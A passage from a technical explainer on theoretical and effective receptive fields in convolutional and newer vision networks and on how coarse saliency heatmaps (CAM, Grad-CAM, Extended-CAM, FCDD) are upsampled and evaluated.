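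They also point out that interpolation would fail completely if a layer transposed the grid, swapping its rows and columns. An overlay would then colour the top right of the image for a cell whose input came from the bottom left. Ordinary classifiers have no such layer, but the example shows that the architecture determines whether grid positions match image positions, so enlarging the grid cannot establish that match.

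### What the field rules out

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel outside a cell's receptive field has no effect on the cell's value. This holds exactly, for every image and any weights the network has learned.

The theoretical receptive field can settle some questions about a heatmap. Suppose VGG-16 classifies a chest X-ray with a metal token in the top right corner, at rows 10–35 and columns 190–215. The cell in row 10 and column 3 of the 14×14 grid, counting from 0, has a theoretical receptive field covering rows 70–223 and columns 0–153. Replacing the token with anything else would leave all 512 of this cell's activations unchanged, so they cannot encode the token.

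A cell's activations depend only on its receptive field, but its heatmap score can also depend on pixels outside it. In CAM, the score depends only on the field because the class weights are fixed. Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients, which in VGG-16 pass back through fully connected layers that receive input from every cell and have ReLUs between them. Removing the token can therefore change the gradients, and so change the score of a cell whose field doesn't include the token. Rescaling the finished map to run from 0 to 1 also makes a cell's colour depend on pixels outside its field, because a change to the highest score alters the colours everywhere.

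The theoretical receptive field does not measure how much the pixels inside it matter. A path from a pixel to a cell may pass through a weight of zero or an activation that the ReLU has set to zero. Some pixels inside the square may have no path to the cell at all, for example because a dilated convolution leaves gaps between the positions its kernel samples. A 3×3 kernel that samples every second position spans 5×5 cells but uses only nine of the 25. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, such convolutions give DeepLab, a network that labels every pixel of an image, a receptive field with a checkerboard-like pattern.

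According to the same textbook, training with a label for every pixel teaches each cell to describe mainly the area around it. A classifier trained with one label per image is not trained this way. Its cells may still describe mainly the areas around them, but the heatmap provides no evidence that they do.

This limit matters for a claim by Carmichael and colleagues about prototype networks, which compare image parts with learned examples and draw a box around the top 5% of an interpolated map. Most such networks had a mean receptive field of 100% of the image, so they conclude that the networks localise to the entire image instead of an object part. They are right that nothing in the architecture confines the evidence to the box. But a pixel can have a path to a cell without noticeably affecting it, and measurements of the pixels' effects can show a much smaller region.

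### Painting whole fields

An interpolated heatmap can miss the pixel that determined a prediction, because a cell's receptive field may be much larger than the patch that interpolation colours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes this as a worst case. Assigning each cell's score to its whole receptive field removes the risk, since the highlighted region then includes every pixel that could have affected the cell.

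Carmichael and colleagues use this projection for the similarity scores in their prototype networks. It works as follows:

1. Start with a map of zeros, the size of the image.
2. For each cell, find the part of its field that lies on the image.
3. Raise every pixel in that region to the cell's score, unless the pixel already has a higher value.

Where fields overlap, each pixel takes the highest score. Their full version also multiplies each score by a very wide Gaussian, which lowers it by about 12% at the midpoint of each edge of the field. They report that this hardly changes how the maps look.

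Suppose the central cell in VGG-16's 7×7 grid has a score of 1 and the rest are zero. Its receptive field covers pixels 6 to 217 along each axis. Colouring that whole field would cover 90% of the image and leave an uncoloured frame six pixels wide, while bilinear interpolation would colour 8% of the image.

When more than one cell is active, the overlay depends on how scores are combined where fields overlap. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right cells both score 1. One field covers pixels 0–121 along each axis and the other covers 102–223, so they share a 20×20-pixel square in the middle of the image. Taking the maximum colours both fields equally, covering 59% of the image. Adding the scores gives the shared square a value of 2, so the brightest spot of the overlay lies in the middle of the image, even though the central cells of the coarse heatmap all score zero.

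Adding the scores also distorts a uniform map. If all 49 cells score 1, a pixel in the centre lies in all 49 fields and gets a total of 49, while a corner pixel lies in only nine and gets 9. A reader would see a bright centre even though every cell has the same score.

The maximum avoids both problems, and Carmichael and colleagues chose it because each prototype's score depends only on its best match in the image. It suits CAM less well, because a CAM class score is the sum or average of all the cells. Several moderate cells may together contribute more than one strong cell, but an overlay that uses the maximum would not show this. The map of zeros also hides every negative score. This makes no difference for the prototype similarity scores, which are never negative, but it would remove the evidence against a class from an unclipped CAM map.

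Dividing each score by the number of pixels in its field before adding would preserve the total, but the centre of a uniform map would still be about five times as bright as the corners. Neither rule can narrow down where in a field the evidence lies, because both give every pixel in the field the same weight.

### When a cell can depend on the whole image

Most classifiers newer than VGG-16 have receptive fields wider than 224 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,311 for Inception-v3 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The figures depend on the implementation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives 427 pixels for torchvision's ResNet-50, 971 for its ResNet-101 and 1,451 for its ResNet-152. The two ResNet-50 figures differ because the implementations reduce the grid at different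 points within each group of blocks.

A deeper network does not always have a larger receptive field. ResNet-34 has fewer layers than ResNet-50, but its field is wider, at 899 pixels. Each ResNet-34 block has two 3×3 convolutions, while each ResNet-50 block has only one, and the 1×1 convolutions around it do not widen the field.

With 427-pixel fields and a 224×224 image, 36 of the 49 cells in torchvision's ResNet-50 have a field that includes every pixel. The other 13 miss only a ten-pixel strip along the right edge, the bottom edge or both, and the mean field covers 98.7% of the image. Painting a cell's whole field therefore gives nearly the entire image one uniform colour, whichever cell is active. The exclusion argument is also almost useless, because hardly any pixels lie outside a given cell's field.

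The receptive field keeps its width in pixels, so it covers a smaller share of a larger input. On a scan of 1,024×1,024 pixels, a 427-pixel field covers at most 17% of the image. Shrinking the scan to 224×224 before classification loses this advantage.

Designers could also build networks with smaller fields, though it is unclear how much this would reduce accuracy. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of field size across well-known networks, and conjectures that recognition needs large fields. Kim, Choi and colleagues found no consistent relationship between field size and accuracy among ResNets and their variants. Wide-ResNet-50-2, with a 427-pixel field, classified 78.5% of images correctly, and ResNet-152, with a 1,451-pixel field, classified 78.3%. Neither comparison varies field size alone. Wide-ResNet-50-2,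 for example, has more channels per layer, which may make up for its smaller field.

Some layers extend the field to the whole image, whatever the image's size. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread, does this during training because it computes these statistics from all activations in the layer. At inference it uses stored statistics and leaves the field unchanged, so heatmaps should be computed in inference mode.

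Squeeze-and-excitation blocks have the same effect at inference too. They average each channel over the whole grid and use the averages to rescale the channels, so every later cell depends on every pixel. Self-attention, the main operation of vision transformers, lets each position draw on other positions across the image. Carmichael and colleagues list a mean receptive field of 100% for prototype networks built on the transformers DeiT, CaiT and Swin. After a layer that combines information from the whole grid, every cell's receptive field covers the entire input, however large the input is.

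## The effective receptive field: how influence is spread inside that region

In most convolutional networks, pixels near the centre of a cell's theoretical receptive field affect the cell far more than pixels near the edge, so painting the whole field in one colour is misleading. Luo and colleagues introduced the term "effective receptive field" for the pixels with a non-negligible effect, and derived how this region grows with the number of layers.

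### Counting paths

When two convolutional layers with kernels three cells wide process a single row of pixels, a cell in the second layer depends on three cells in the first, and each of those depends on three pixels. Nine paths therefore lead to the second-layer cell from a field of five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths from left to right. If all the kernel weights are equal, a small change to the middle pixel changes the cell three times as much as the same change to a pixel at either end.

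More layers make the difference much larger. With three layers, the path counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With 20 layers, the field is 41 pixels wide, and the middle pixel has about 377 million paths while each end pixel still has one. In a two-dimensional image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the central pixel has about 10¹⁷ times as many paths as a corner pixel.

### From path counts to a Gaussian

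Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. They assign a gradient of 1 to the cell and 0 to all other cells in its layer, then backpropagate these values to the image. Each layer convolves the gradients with its kernel, so the single 1 spreads over three positions, then five, then seven.

With $n$ layers and kernels of $k$ equal weights, the influence of pixel $t$ is the coefficient of $z^t$ in

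$$(1+z+z^2+\dots+z^{k-1})^n.$$

For $k=2$, the path counts are the binomial coefficients from row $n$ of Pascal's triangle. For $k=3$ and $n=2$, they are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

Dividing each kernel's weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. A pixel's share of the total influence then equals the probability that a random walk of $n$ steps ends at that pixel. With three equal weights, each step goes one pixel left, one pixel right or nowhere, with equal probability. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such steps has roughly a Gaussian distribution. The variances of the steps add up, which gives a standard deviation of

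$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, the standard deviation is about 3.65 pixels. Two standard deviations on either side of the center cover about 15 pixels of the theoretical field's 41-pixel width. The central 15×15 square makes up 13% of the field's area but accounts for about 92% of the influence.

The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the standard deviation grows with its square root. The effective field therefore takes up a smaller and smaller share of the theoretical one:

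| Layers of 3×3 kernels | Theoretical width | Two standard deviations each way | Share of the theoretical area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 44% |
| 20 | 41 | 15 | 13% |
| 80 | 161 | 29 | 3% |

Larger kernels spread influence more evenly. Four layers of 11×11 kernels also have a 41-pixel field, but their standard deviation is 6.3 pixels, so the region within two standard deviations of the center is 25 pixels wide instead of 15.

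Real kernels have unequal weights. If those weights are positive, the Gaussian becomes narrower or wider, but its width still grows with the square root of the depth. A three-cell kernel spreads influence most widely when half of its weight is at each end, and even then the standard deviation is only 4.5 pixels after 20 layers.

Before training, the weights are random with a mean of zero, so positive and negative gradients cancel on average. Luo and colleagues therefore look at the variance of the gradients and show that it has the same Gaussian shape. The typical size of a gradient is the square root of this variance, so it falls off more slowly than the variance does. In the 20-layer example, the typical size follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5.2 pixels.

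Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, reached the same square-root law by working forward from the input, following a single bright pixel as its activation diffuses over more and more cells through layers of uniform kernels. They also examined the kernels of VGG-11 after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smooth patterns dominated in every layer except the first. Uniform kernels are therefore a cruder model of the first layer than of the others.

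### Tests on constructed networks

Luo and colleagues checked the theory on artificial networks of different depths. They counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its influence exceeded 4.55% of the central pixel's, and defined the field's size as the square root of the number of such pixels. In the 20-layer example, this definition gives about 16 pixels, close to the 15 above.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the effective size rose with depth at a slope of 0.56, and its ratio to the theoretical size had a slope of −0.43. The theory predicts 0.5 and −0.5. At the measured slope, a network with four times as many layers has an effective field about 2.2 times as wide, instead of the predicted 2 times. The effective field still grew much more slowly than the theoretical one.

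Other components change the picture in different ways:

- **ReLU** made the fields somewhat less Gaussian. It often sets the central cell to zero, and then no pixel has any gradient at all. Averaging over 100 runs with different weights and inputs brought back a much more regular shape.
- **Subsampling** widened the field considerably when Luo and colleagues gave three of 15 convolutional layers a stride of 2. Each of these layers doubles the cumulative stride.
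- **Dilation** also widened it, but produced a rectangular field instead of a round one.
- **Skip connections** make the field smaller. A path that takes the skip connection bypasses the kernels, so it moves no distance sideways.

Subsampling can remove the concentration at the centre. If the stride equals the kernel's width, neighbouring windows don't overlap, and every pixel in the theoretical field has exactly one path to the cell. Tomasini and colleagues show that the effective field then grows exponentially with depth. With equal weights, all pixels in the theoretical field have equal influence.

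### Measurements on trained networks

Luo and colleagues also measured two ResNets before and after training. The first classified 32×32-pixel images. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, larger than the image, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. The second labelled the pixels of street scenes and had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, and a disc 150 pixels across covers 7% of the theoretical field.

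Training therefore widens the effective field, at least in these two networks, and the training objective can also affect its width. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) compared versions of one network trained with different emphasis on classifying images correctly relative to modelling the images themselves. The effective field was very narrow when training put little emphasis on classification, and close to that of an ordinary ResNet when it put more. The architecture, and therefore the theoretical field, was the same in every version.

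The dead pixel test paper by Kim, Choi and colleagues measured the effective receptive fields of the classifiers that come with torchvision. For each image in a collection of bird photographs, they averaged the channels of the central cell in the last 7×7 grid and computed the gradient of that average with respect to every input pixel. They set negative gradients to zero, averaged the results over all the photographs and fitted a Gaussian.

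| Network | Theoretical width | Fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 75 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical receptive field more than triples, while the effective field gets slightly smaller. Kim, Choi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the law that the effective field grows with the square root of depth. But that law describes plain stacks of layers, and ResNets have a skip connection in every block. If much of the influence passes through these connections, extra blocks widen the effective field very little, which would explain the result.

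### Covering parts of the image

An earlier experiment measured the fields without gradients. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with the same architecture, one trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. They proceeded as follows for each channel:

1. From 200,000 images, select those that activate the channel most strongly.
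2. Cover a small part of the image with a random 11×11-pixel patch, and record how much the activation changes.
3. Move the patch in steps of three pixels, which gives about 5,000 covered versions of each image.
4. Centre the resulting map of changes on the cell with the highest activation, and average the maps over the selected images.

The table gives the average width of the measured fields in pixels.

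| Layer | Theoretical | Places network | Objects network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The measured field is almost as wide as the theoretical one in the first pooling layer, but in the last it is 37% as wide and covers about 14% of the theoretical field's area. The two networks were trained on different photographs but have nearly identical average fields, so the architecture seems to have determined most of the width here.

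The figures for the last layer vary by about ±20 pixels, which suggests that the channels of a single cell can have quite different effective receptive fields. Each class's heatmap weights these channels differently, so one average footprint may not fit every class equally well.

Covering pixels shows what happens when image content is removed, which is closer to what most readers want to know from a heatmap. But if either of two details is enough to activate a channel, covering one at a time changes little, so the test misses both. Zhou and colleagues also used only the images with the highest activations, and a channel may respond to a wider or narrower region in ordinary images.

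### Uneven influence between neighbouring pixels

Kim, Choi and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern inside the effective receptive fields of ResNets. Adjacent pixels can differ greatly in influence, whereas in a Gaussian, influence declines smoothly from the centre.

The pattern comes from kernels of odd width with a stride of 2. Along a row, a three-cell kernel first covers cells 0, 1 and 2, then cells 2, 3 and 4, so cell 2 belongs to two windows and cell 1 to one. In two dimensions, some cells feed four windows, others two and others one. ResNets also contain 1×1 convolutions with a stride of 2, which skip three quarters of the cells. Stacking several such layers amplifies the imbalance. VGG networks avoid this cause because their 2×2 pooling windows don't overlap.

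The "dead pixel test" is the same measurement made on the network's final output, where the pattern also appears. The weak pixels still contribute a little, so they are only partially dead. To remove the pattern, Kim, Choi and colleagues added a row and a column of zeros to each affected kernel, which made its width even, and then continued training. The checkerboard disappeared, but ResNet-101's accuracy on a dataset of 101 object classes fell from 95.3% to 94.1%.

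The repaired networks did better with tiny details. In one test, the networks had to tell whether an 8×8-pixel square somewhere in the image was black or red. ResNet-101 took 28.2 passes through the training images on average to exceed 90% accuracy, and the repaired version took 10.2. The position of a small detail can thus affect how easily a network learns to use it. A projection that gives neighbouring pixels almost equal scores doesn't show this variation.

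### Newer architectures

The Gaussian shape depends on many layers with small kernels, and several newer architectures are designed differently. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared ResNet-101 with SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, two networks with very large kernels. ResNet-101 had a small field in which influence declined gradually from the centre. The large-kernel networks had much wider fields, but influence was either nearly uniform across distances or strong in unexpected places. Wang and Xi's own network combines kernels 7, 9 and 11 cells wide to get a wide field in which influence still declines gradually.

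Effective receptive fields differ between vision transformers. In a comparison in *MFil-Mamba* (2026), DeiT-S's field covered the whole image but was strongest at the centre. Swin-T, which restricts attention to local windows, had a much more local field, as did ResNet-50.

The same comparison included VMamba-T, a state-space model, which processes image patches in sequence and carries information from one to the next. Its field covered the whole image but contained a visible cross, caused by the directions in which the model scans the patches. *SF-Mamba* (2026) found a lopsided field in MambaVision, which scans in only one direction. Up to the stage tested, the central position received almost nothing from the lower part of the image beyond what the convolutions supplied. A symmetrical footprint of any width would therefore be wrong for such a model.

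*Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) measures fields before and after training and describes its own model's field as the only smooth, symmetric and uniform one. These papers compare colour pictures and use them to support their own designs, so they are better evidence about the fields' shape than about their size.

The choice of measure also affects the apparent width. *SF-Mamba* uses squared gradients, whereas *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* uses gradient magnitudes. Squaring a Gaussian reduces its standard deviation by about 29%, so the same network's field can appear narrower when measured with squared gradients.

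### What gradients and averages leave out

The derivation by Luo and colleagues assumes that all layers have the same kernel or, for random weights, the same variance up to a constant factor. For ReLU networks, it also assumes that the gradients are independent of the weights, which is not strictly true. The central limit theorem only guarantees that the total influence within a region approaches the Gaussian value. The influence of individual pixels can still deviate from the Gaussian, as the checkerboard shows.

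A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a pixel, which can differ from the effect of removing the pixel's content. Suppose the two largest activations in a max-pooling window are 10 and 9.9, and they come from different parts of the image. The part that produced the 10 gets all the gradient, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.1, because the maximum is then 9.9.

Averaging over images causes a different problem. Kim, Choi and colleagues note that the gradients for a single image are sparse and depend on the image, and that the smooth shape emerges only after averaging over many. If the cell responded to one small spot in each image, and the spot's position varied, the average would still be a broad, smooth patch, too wide for every individual image. It could also be misplaced for a particular image if the decisive detail lay near the edge of the theoretical field.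 Finding the pixels that mattered in one image requires a separate calculation for that image.

### How far a painted field overstates influence

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured the smallest central rectangle of the image that contained 50% or 99% of the contributions to the central cell, using 50 photographs resized to 1,024×1,024 pixels. *FFNet* (2024) applied the same measure to more recent networks, including ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 7×7 kernels, and FastViT-MA36, which uses attention across the whole image.

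| Network | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| Swin-B | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| FastViT-MA36 | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 98.6% |

The theoretical field of torchvision's ResNet-101 would cover 90% of such an image. Colouring the whole field would mark an area four times as large as the one that contains 99% of the influence, and 28 times as large as the one that contains half.

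For RepLKNet-31, which has kernels of up to 31×31 cells, colouring the whole receptive field evenly is nearly accurate. Half of the influence comes from 43% of the image, compared with 50% if the influence were spread perfectly evenly. FastViT-MA36 is an intermediate case. Almost the whole image has some influence, but half of that influence comes from a tenth of the area, so even colouring would still be misleading.

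Input size also matters. On a 224×224 image, ResNet-50's fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, so two standard deviations each way span 256 pixels, which is wider than the image. The painted field is then wrong mainly because it shows influence as uniform. If the Gaussian is centred on the cell's theoretical field, half of the influence within the image comes from a disc covering about 27% of the image.

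Bilinear interpolation makes the opposite error for this network. According to the fitted Gaussian, the pixels under a cell's 64×64-pixel tent account for only about 18% of the cell's average influence, even if the tent is centred correctly.

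## Spreading each cell as a Gaussian of measured width

Kim and colleagues proposed Gaussian upsampling in 2020. They measure the width of a network's effective receptive field, which is roughly Gaussian, and spread each cell's score over the image as a Gaussian of that width. The method is meant to reflect both how far a cell's input region extends, which bilinear interpolation doesn't account for, and how unevenly influence is spread inside it, which painting the theoretical receptive field doesn't show. They combined it with the cell-by-cell formula and called the result Extended-CAM.

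### The formula and its fit to VGG-16

For a grid of $u\times v$ cells and an image of $w\times h$ pixels, the score at pixel $(x,y)$ is

$$L(x,y)=\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-\frac{w}{u}i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}-\frac{(y-\frac{h}{v}j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right].$$

Here $i$ counts cells along the horizontal axis and $j$ along the vertical. The factor $w/u$ is the cumulative stride, which is 16 for VGG-16's 14×14 grid. Each cell contributes a Gaussian whose peak value is the cell's score, and the overlay is the sum of these Gaussians. Each pixel's value depends on all the cells instead of only the nearest four, although distant cells contribute very little.

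Kim and colleagues found the two widths by fitting a Gaussian to VGG-16's gradients, averaged over many images. The standard deviations were 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically. The Gaussian accounted for 99% of the variation in the averaged gradients (R² = 0.99).

The widths are plausible. If the weights within each of the 13 convolution kernels were equal, and each of the four pooling layers picked every cell in its window equally often, summing the layers' variances would give a standard deviation of 26.5 pixels. The measured values are 20–26% larger, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that training widens the effective receptive field.

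The formula has two small flaws. If the cells are numbered from 0, it puts their centres at 0, 16, 32 and so on, 7.5 pixels short of the true centres of their receptive fields. The total weight that a pixel receives also varies across the image. With the centres in the right positions, the total is about 26 in the middle and a quarter of that in the corners, so the overlay of a uniform heatmap has a bright centre, as it does when receptive fields are added. Dividing each pixel's score by its total weight would correct this.

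### How much of the image one cell colours

The table compares the three projections for one central cell of VGG-16's last convolutional layer on a 224×224 image. The last column gives the share of the cell's average influence that comes from the region, according to the fitted Gaussian.

| Projection | Region | Pixels | Share of the image | Share of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Whole tent, 32×32 | 1,024 | 2% | 14% |
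| Gaussian | Within one standard deviation | 3,331 | 7% | 39% |
| Gaussian | Within two standard deviations | 13,323 | 27% | 86% |
| Theoretical field | Whole field, 196×196 | 38,416 | 77% | over 99% |

On average, interpolation thus colours much less than the region that affects a cell, and painting the whole receptive field colours more. If a metal token on an X-ray lies 40 pixels to the side of the cell's centre, the tent leaves it uncoloured, although a pixel there has 45% as much influence as one at the centre. Painting the whole field gives a pixel 90 pixels to the side the same colour as the centre, although it has only about 2% of the centre's influence.

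Thresholding makes the difference even larger. At 50% of the cell's score, the bilinear region has 164 pixels and the Gaussian region about 4,600.

The wider footprint loses detail. Suppose that two cells in the same row, 48 pixels apart, each score 1 and all the others score zero. Bilinear interpolation shows two patches with a 16-pixel gap between them. Gaussian upsampling gives a score of 1.32 at each of the two centres and 1.50 halfway between them, so the overlay shows one patch, brightest where the coarse heatmap is zero. This is appropriate if both cells responded to something between them, which is possible given their receptive fields. If they responded to two separate lesions, the overlay is brightest over healthy tissue.

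Neighbouring cells with opposite signs largely cancel out. If one cell scores 1 and the cell to its left scores −1, the overlay peaks at only 0.30, 24 pixels to the right of the positive cell's centre. Kim and colleagues see this blending as an advantage because it lets negative evidence lower the scores around it without a ReLU. But the blending can also shift the peak by more than a cell.

### Measuring the drop in confidence

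Kim and colleagues evaluated their maps with average drop, a measure from *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017). That paper also introduced a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently at each position, so that the heatmap covers whole objects and repeated objects better.

The measure compares the classifier's confidence in a class for the full image, $Y_n$, with its confidence when the heatmap masks part of the image, $O_n$. Over $N$ images, the average drop is

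$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;Y_n-O_n)}{Y_n}.$$

If masking reduces the confidence from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. If the confidence rises, the drop counts as zero, and a companion measure gives the percentage of images for which this happens. A good heatmap should have a low average drop, because it keeps the pixels that the classifier needs.

The original version of the test multiplies each pixel by its heatmap score. *Grad-CAM++* used this version, and so did Kim and colleagues in their first experiment. They reported an average drop of 21.89% for Extended-CAM, compared with 46.56% for Grad-CAM and 36.84% for Grad-CAM++.

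The two baselines are probably not valid for this comparison. Kim and colleagues state that they used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, but their baseline figures of 46.56 and 36.84 exactly match those that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported for ImageNet. The percentages of images with increased confidence, 13.42 and 17.05, also match the ImageNet results. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Chattopadhyay and colleagues got average drops of 28.54% for Grad-CAM and 19.53% for Grad-CAM++. Against these figures, Extended-CAM would still beat Grad-CAM but would be slightly worse than Grad-CAM++. This comparison is also rough, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues had fine-tuned their VGG-16 on the VOC photographs, and the two networks may have differed.

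This version of the test also favours wide maps. For example, *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports an average drop of only 0.15% for a deliberately uninformative map. The second experiment by Kim and colleagues was the fixed-area test mentioned earlier, which keeps the top 50% of pixels for every method.

### Swapping the projection

In the fixed-area experiment, Kim and colleagues tried bilinear and Gaussian upsampling with each of three formulas for the coarse heatmap. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods, because only the projection changes within a row.

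| Formula for the coarse heatmap | Average drop, bilinear | Average drop, Gaussian | Confidence rises, bilinear | Confidence rises, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.94 | 43.64 | 16.39 | 17.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.60 | 47.79 | 15.10 | 13.99 |
| Cell by cell | 79.23 | 39.86 | 4.02 | 20.72 |

Gaussian upsampling reduces the average drop by 4.3 points for Grad-CAM and increases it by 2.2 points for Grad-CAM++. For the cell-by-cell formula, it reduces the drop by 39.4 points, which changes the worst result in the table to the best. If Gaussian upsampling only represented the cells' input regions more accurately, it should help all three formulas, so the mixed result needs another explanation.

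Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the amount of smoothing. They argue that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ already smooth the heatmap implicitly, because they combine each channel's gradients into one weight for all positions, while Gaussian upsampling smooths it explicitly. The cell-by-cell formula with bilinear interpolation has neither kind and does worst. The same formula with Gaussian upsampling has only explicit smoothing, at a width taken from the network, and does best. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with Gaussian upsampling have both kinds, which Kim and colleagues consider too much.

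This explanation fits the cell-by-cell results and the increase for Grad-CAM++, but it fits Grad-CAM less well. If Grad-CAM already includes implicit smoothing, adding more should not have improved the result.

The term "implicit smoothing" is also somewhat misleading. Averaging the gradients removes differences between the weights at different positions but leaves the activations unchanged. If a channel is active in only one cell, its contribution to the Grad-CAM map stays in that cell, whereas a Gaussian would spread it to the neighbours. Averaging can also change which cell ranks highest, as in the earlier 2×2 example, and blurring the correct map might not produce the same error.

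### Matched width or smoothing alone

Smoothing a cell-by-cell map helps a great deal in this test, but the results do not show that the width has to match the effective receptive field. Kim and colleagues report scores for only one pair of widths, on one network. They also tried a standard deviation of 20 pixels, but say only that the resulting maps looked quite similar to Grad-CAM's. If the scores were similar too, a width of 20 would be worse than the measured 32. Even then, a width of 45 might be better than 32.

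Any sufficiently wide blur would have nearly the same effect as Gaussian upsampling. A bilinear tent has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{6}$ times the stride, or 6.5 pixels for VGG-16. When a Gaussian blur follows bilinear interpolation, the variances add, so a blur with a standard deviation of 31.1 pixels gives each cell a footprint with a standard deviation of about 31.8 pixels. The overlay is then almost identical to one made by Gaussian upsampling, except at the border. The proposal therefore differs from ordinary smoothing in how it chooses the width.

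The masking test could favour a wide blur for reasons unrelated to receptive fields:

- A cell-by-cell map can alternate between positive and negative cells. Keeping the top half of its pixels may then cut the photograph into scattered pieces with many artificial edges, which could confuse the classifier. Blurring produces larger connected regions.
- Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero. If fewer than half of the pixels score above zero, ties decide which other pixels stay visible. After Gaussian upsampling, the pixels nearest to the active cells come next.
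- The formula favours the middle of the image, where photographers often place the object.

Kim and colleagues did not compare their maps with a fixed patch in the middle of the image, which would have tested the last explanation.

A stronger experiment would apply a range of widths to the same coarse heatmaps and repeat this for networks with different effective receptive fields. If the receptive field determines the best width, VGG-16 should do best near 32 pixels and the last layer of ResNet-50 near 64 pixels, the standard deviation that Kim, Choi and colleagues fitted for it. If the same width worked best for both networks, object size or the masking procedure would be a better explanation than the receptive field.

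### Gaussian upsampling in anomaly detection

Several widths have been tested for a related task, anomaly detection. Anomaly detectors are used to find defects, such as a scratch on a metal part, and are often trained mainly or only on images of intact products. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski et al., 2020) introduced Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a detector whose output is itself a coarse heatmap.

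FCDD has no fully connected layers. The network produces a list of numbers $z$ for each cell, and the cell's anomaly score is

$$H=\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2+1}-1,$$

which is zero if all the numbers are zero and grows with their size. Write $\bar H$ for the average score over all cells. The training loss is $\bar H$ for a normal image and $-\log(1-e^{-\bar H})$ for an anomalous one. An anomalous image with an average score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one with an average of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore pushes scores down on normal images and up on anomalous ones.

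FCDD's network outputs the scores directly, so class weights and gradients cannot distort them as they can in Grad-CAM. This makes FCDD a cleaner test of the projection. The loss does not specify which cells should have high scores, but the limited receptive field links scores to positions because a cell cannot respond to a defect outside its field.

The projection works as follows:

1. Start with a map of zeros, the size of the image.
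2. For each cell, find the centre of its theoretical receptive field.
3. Place a Gaussian there, multiply it by the cell's score and add it to the map.

Locating the centres from the receptive fields avoids the 7.5-pixel shift in the Extended-CAM formula. But Liznerski and colleagues chose the Gaussian's width empirically rather than measuring it. Their main experiments on MVTec-AD, a set of product photographs with defects marked pixel by pixel, used a 28×28 grid, a 62×62-pixel receptive field and a standard deviation of 12 pixels.

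They scored the maps by pixel AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal pixel. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. As the standard deviation grew from 4 to 14 pixels, the pixel AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.922.

Liznerski and colleagues report no bilinear baseline, but the narrowest Gaussian is a reasonable substitute. A 28×28 grid on a 224×224 image has a stride of 8 pixels, so the bilinear tent has a standard deviation of 3.3 pixels, slightly less than the Gaussian's 4. Bilinear interpolation would therefore probably have scored close to the Gaussian's 0.857, and most of the 0.065 gain would come from spreading each cell more widely than interpolation does.

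The best width may also be close to that of the effective receptive field. Six 3×3 convolutions and three pooling layers, arranged as at the start of VGG-11, have exactly the same receptive field and stride as FCDD. With equal weights, their effective field would have a standard deviation of 10.7 pixels, or about 13 if training widened it as much as it did in VGG-16. The sweep is therefore consistent with the idea that the width should match the network. It is equally consistent with the explanation that defects are usually larger than a cell and that averaging over neighbouring cells removes noise. Measuring the effective field of each network in such a sweep could distinguish the two explanations.

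### Larger receptive fields make localisation worse

When Liznerski and colleagues increased the receptive field from 53 to 243 pixels, the pixel AUC on MVTec-AD fell from 0.88 to 0.75.

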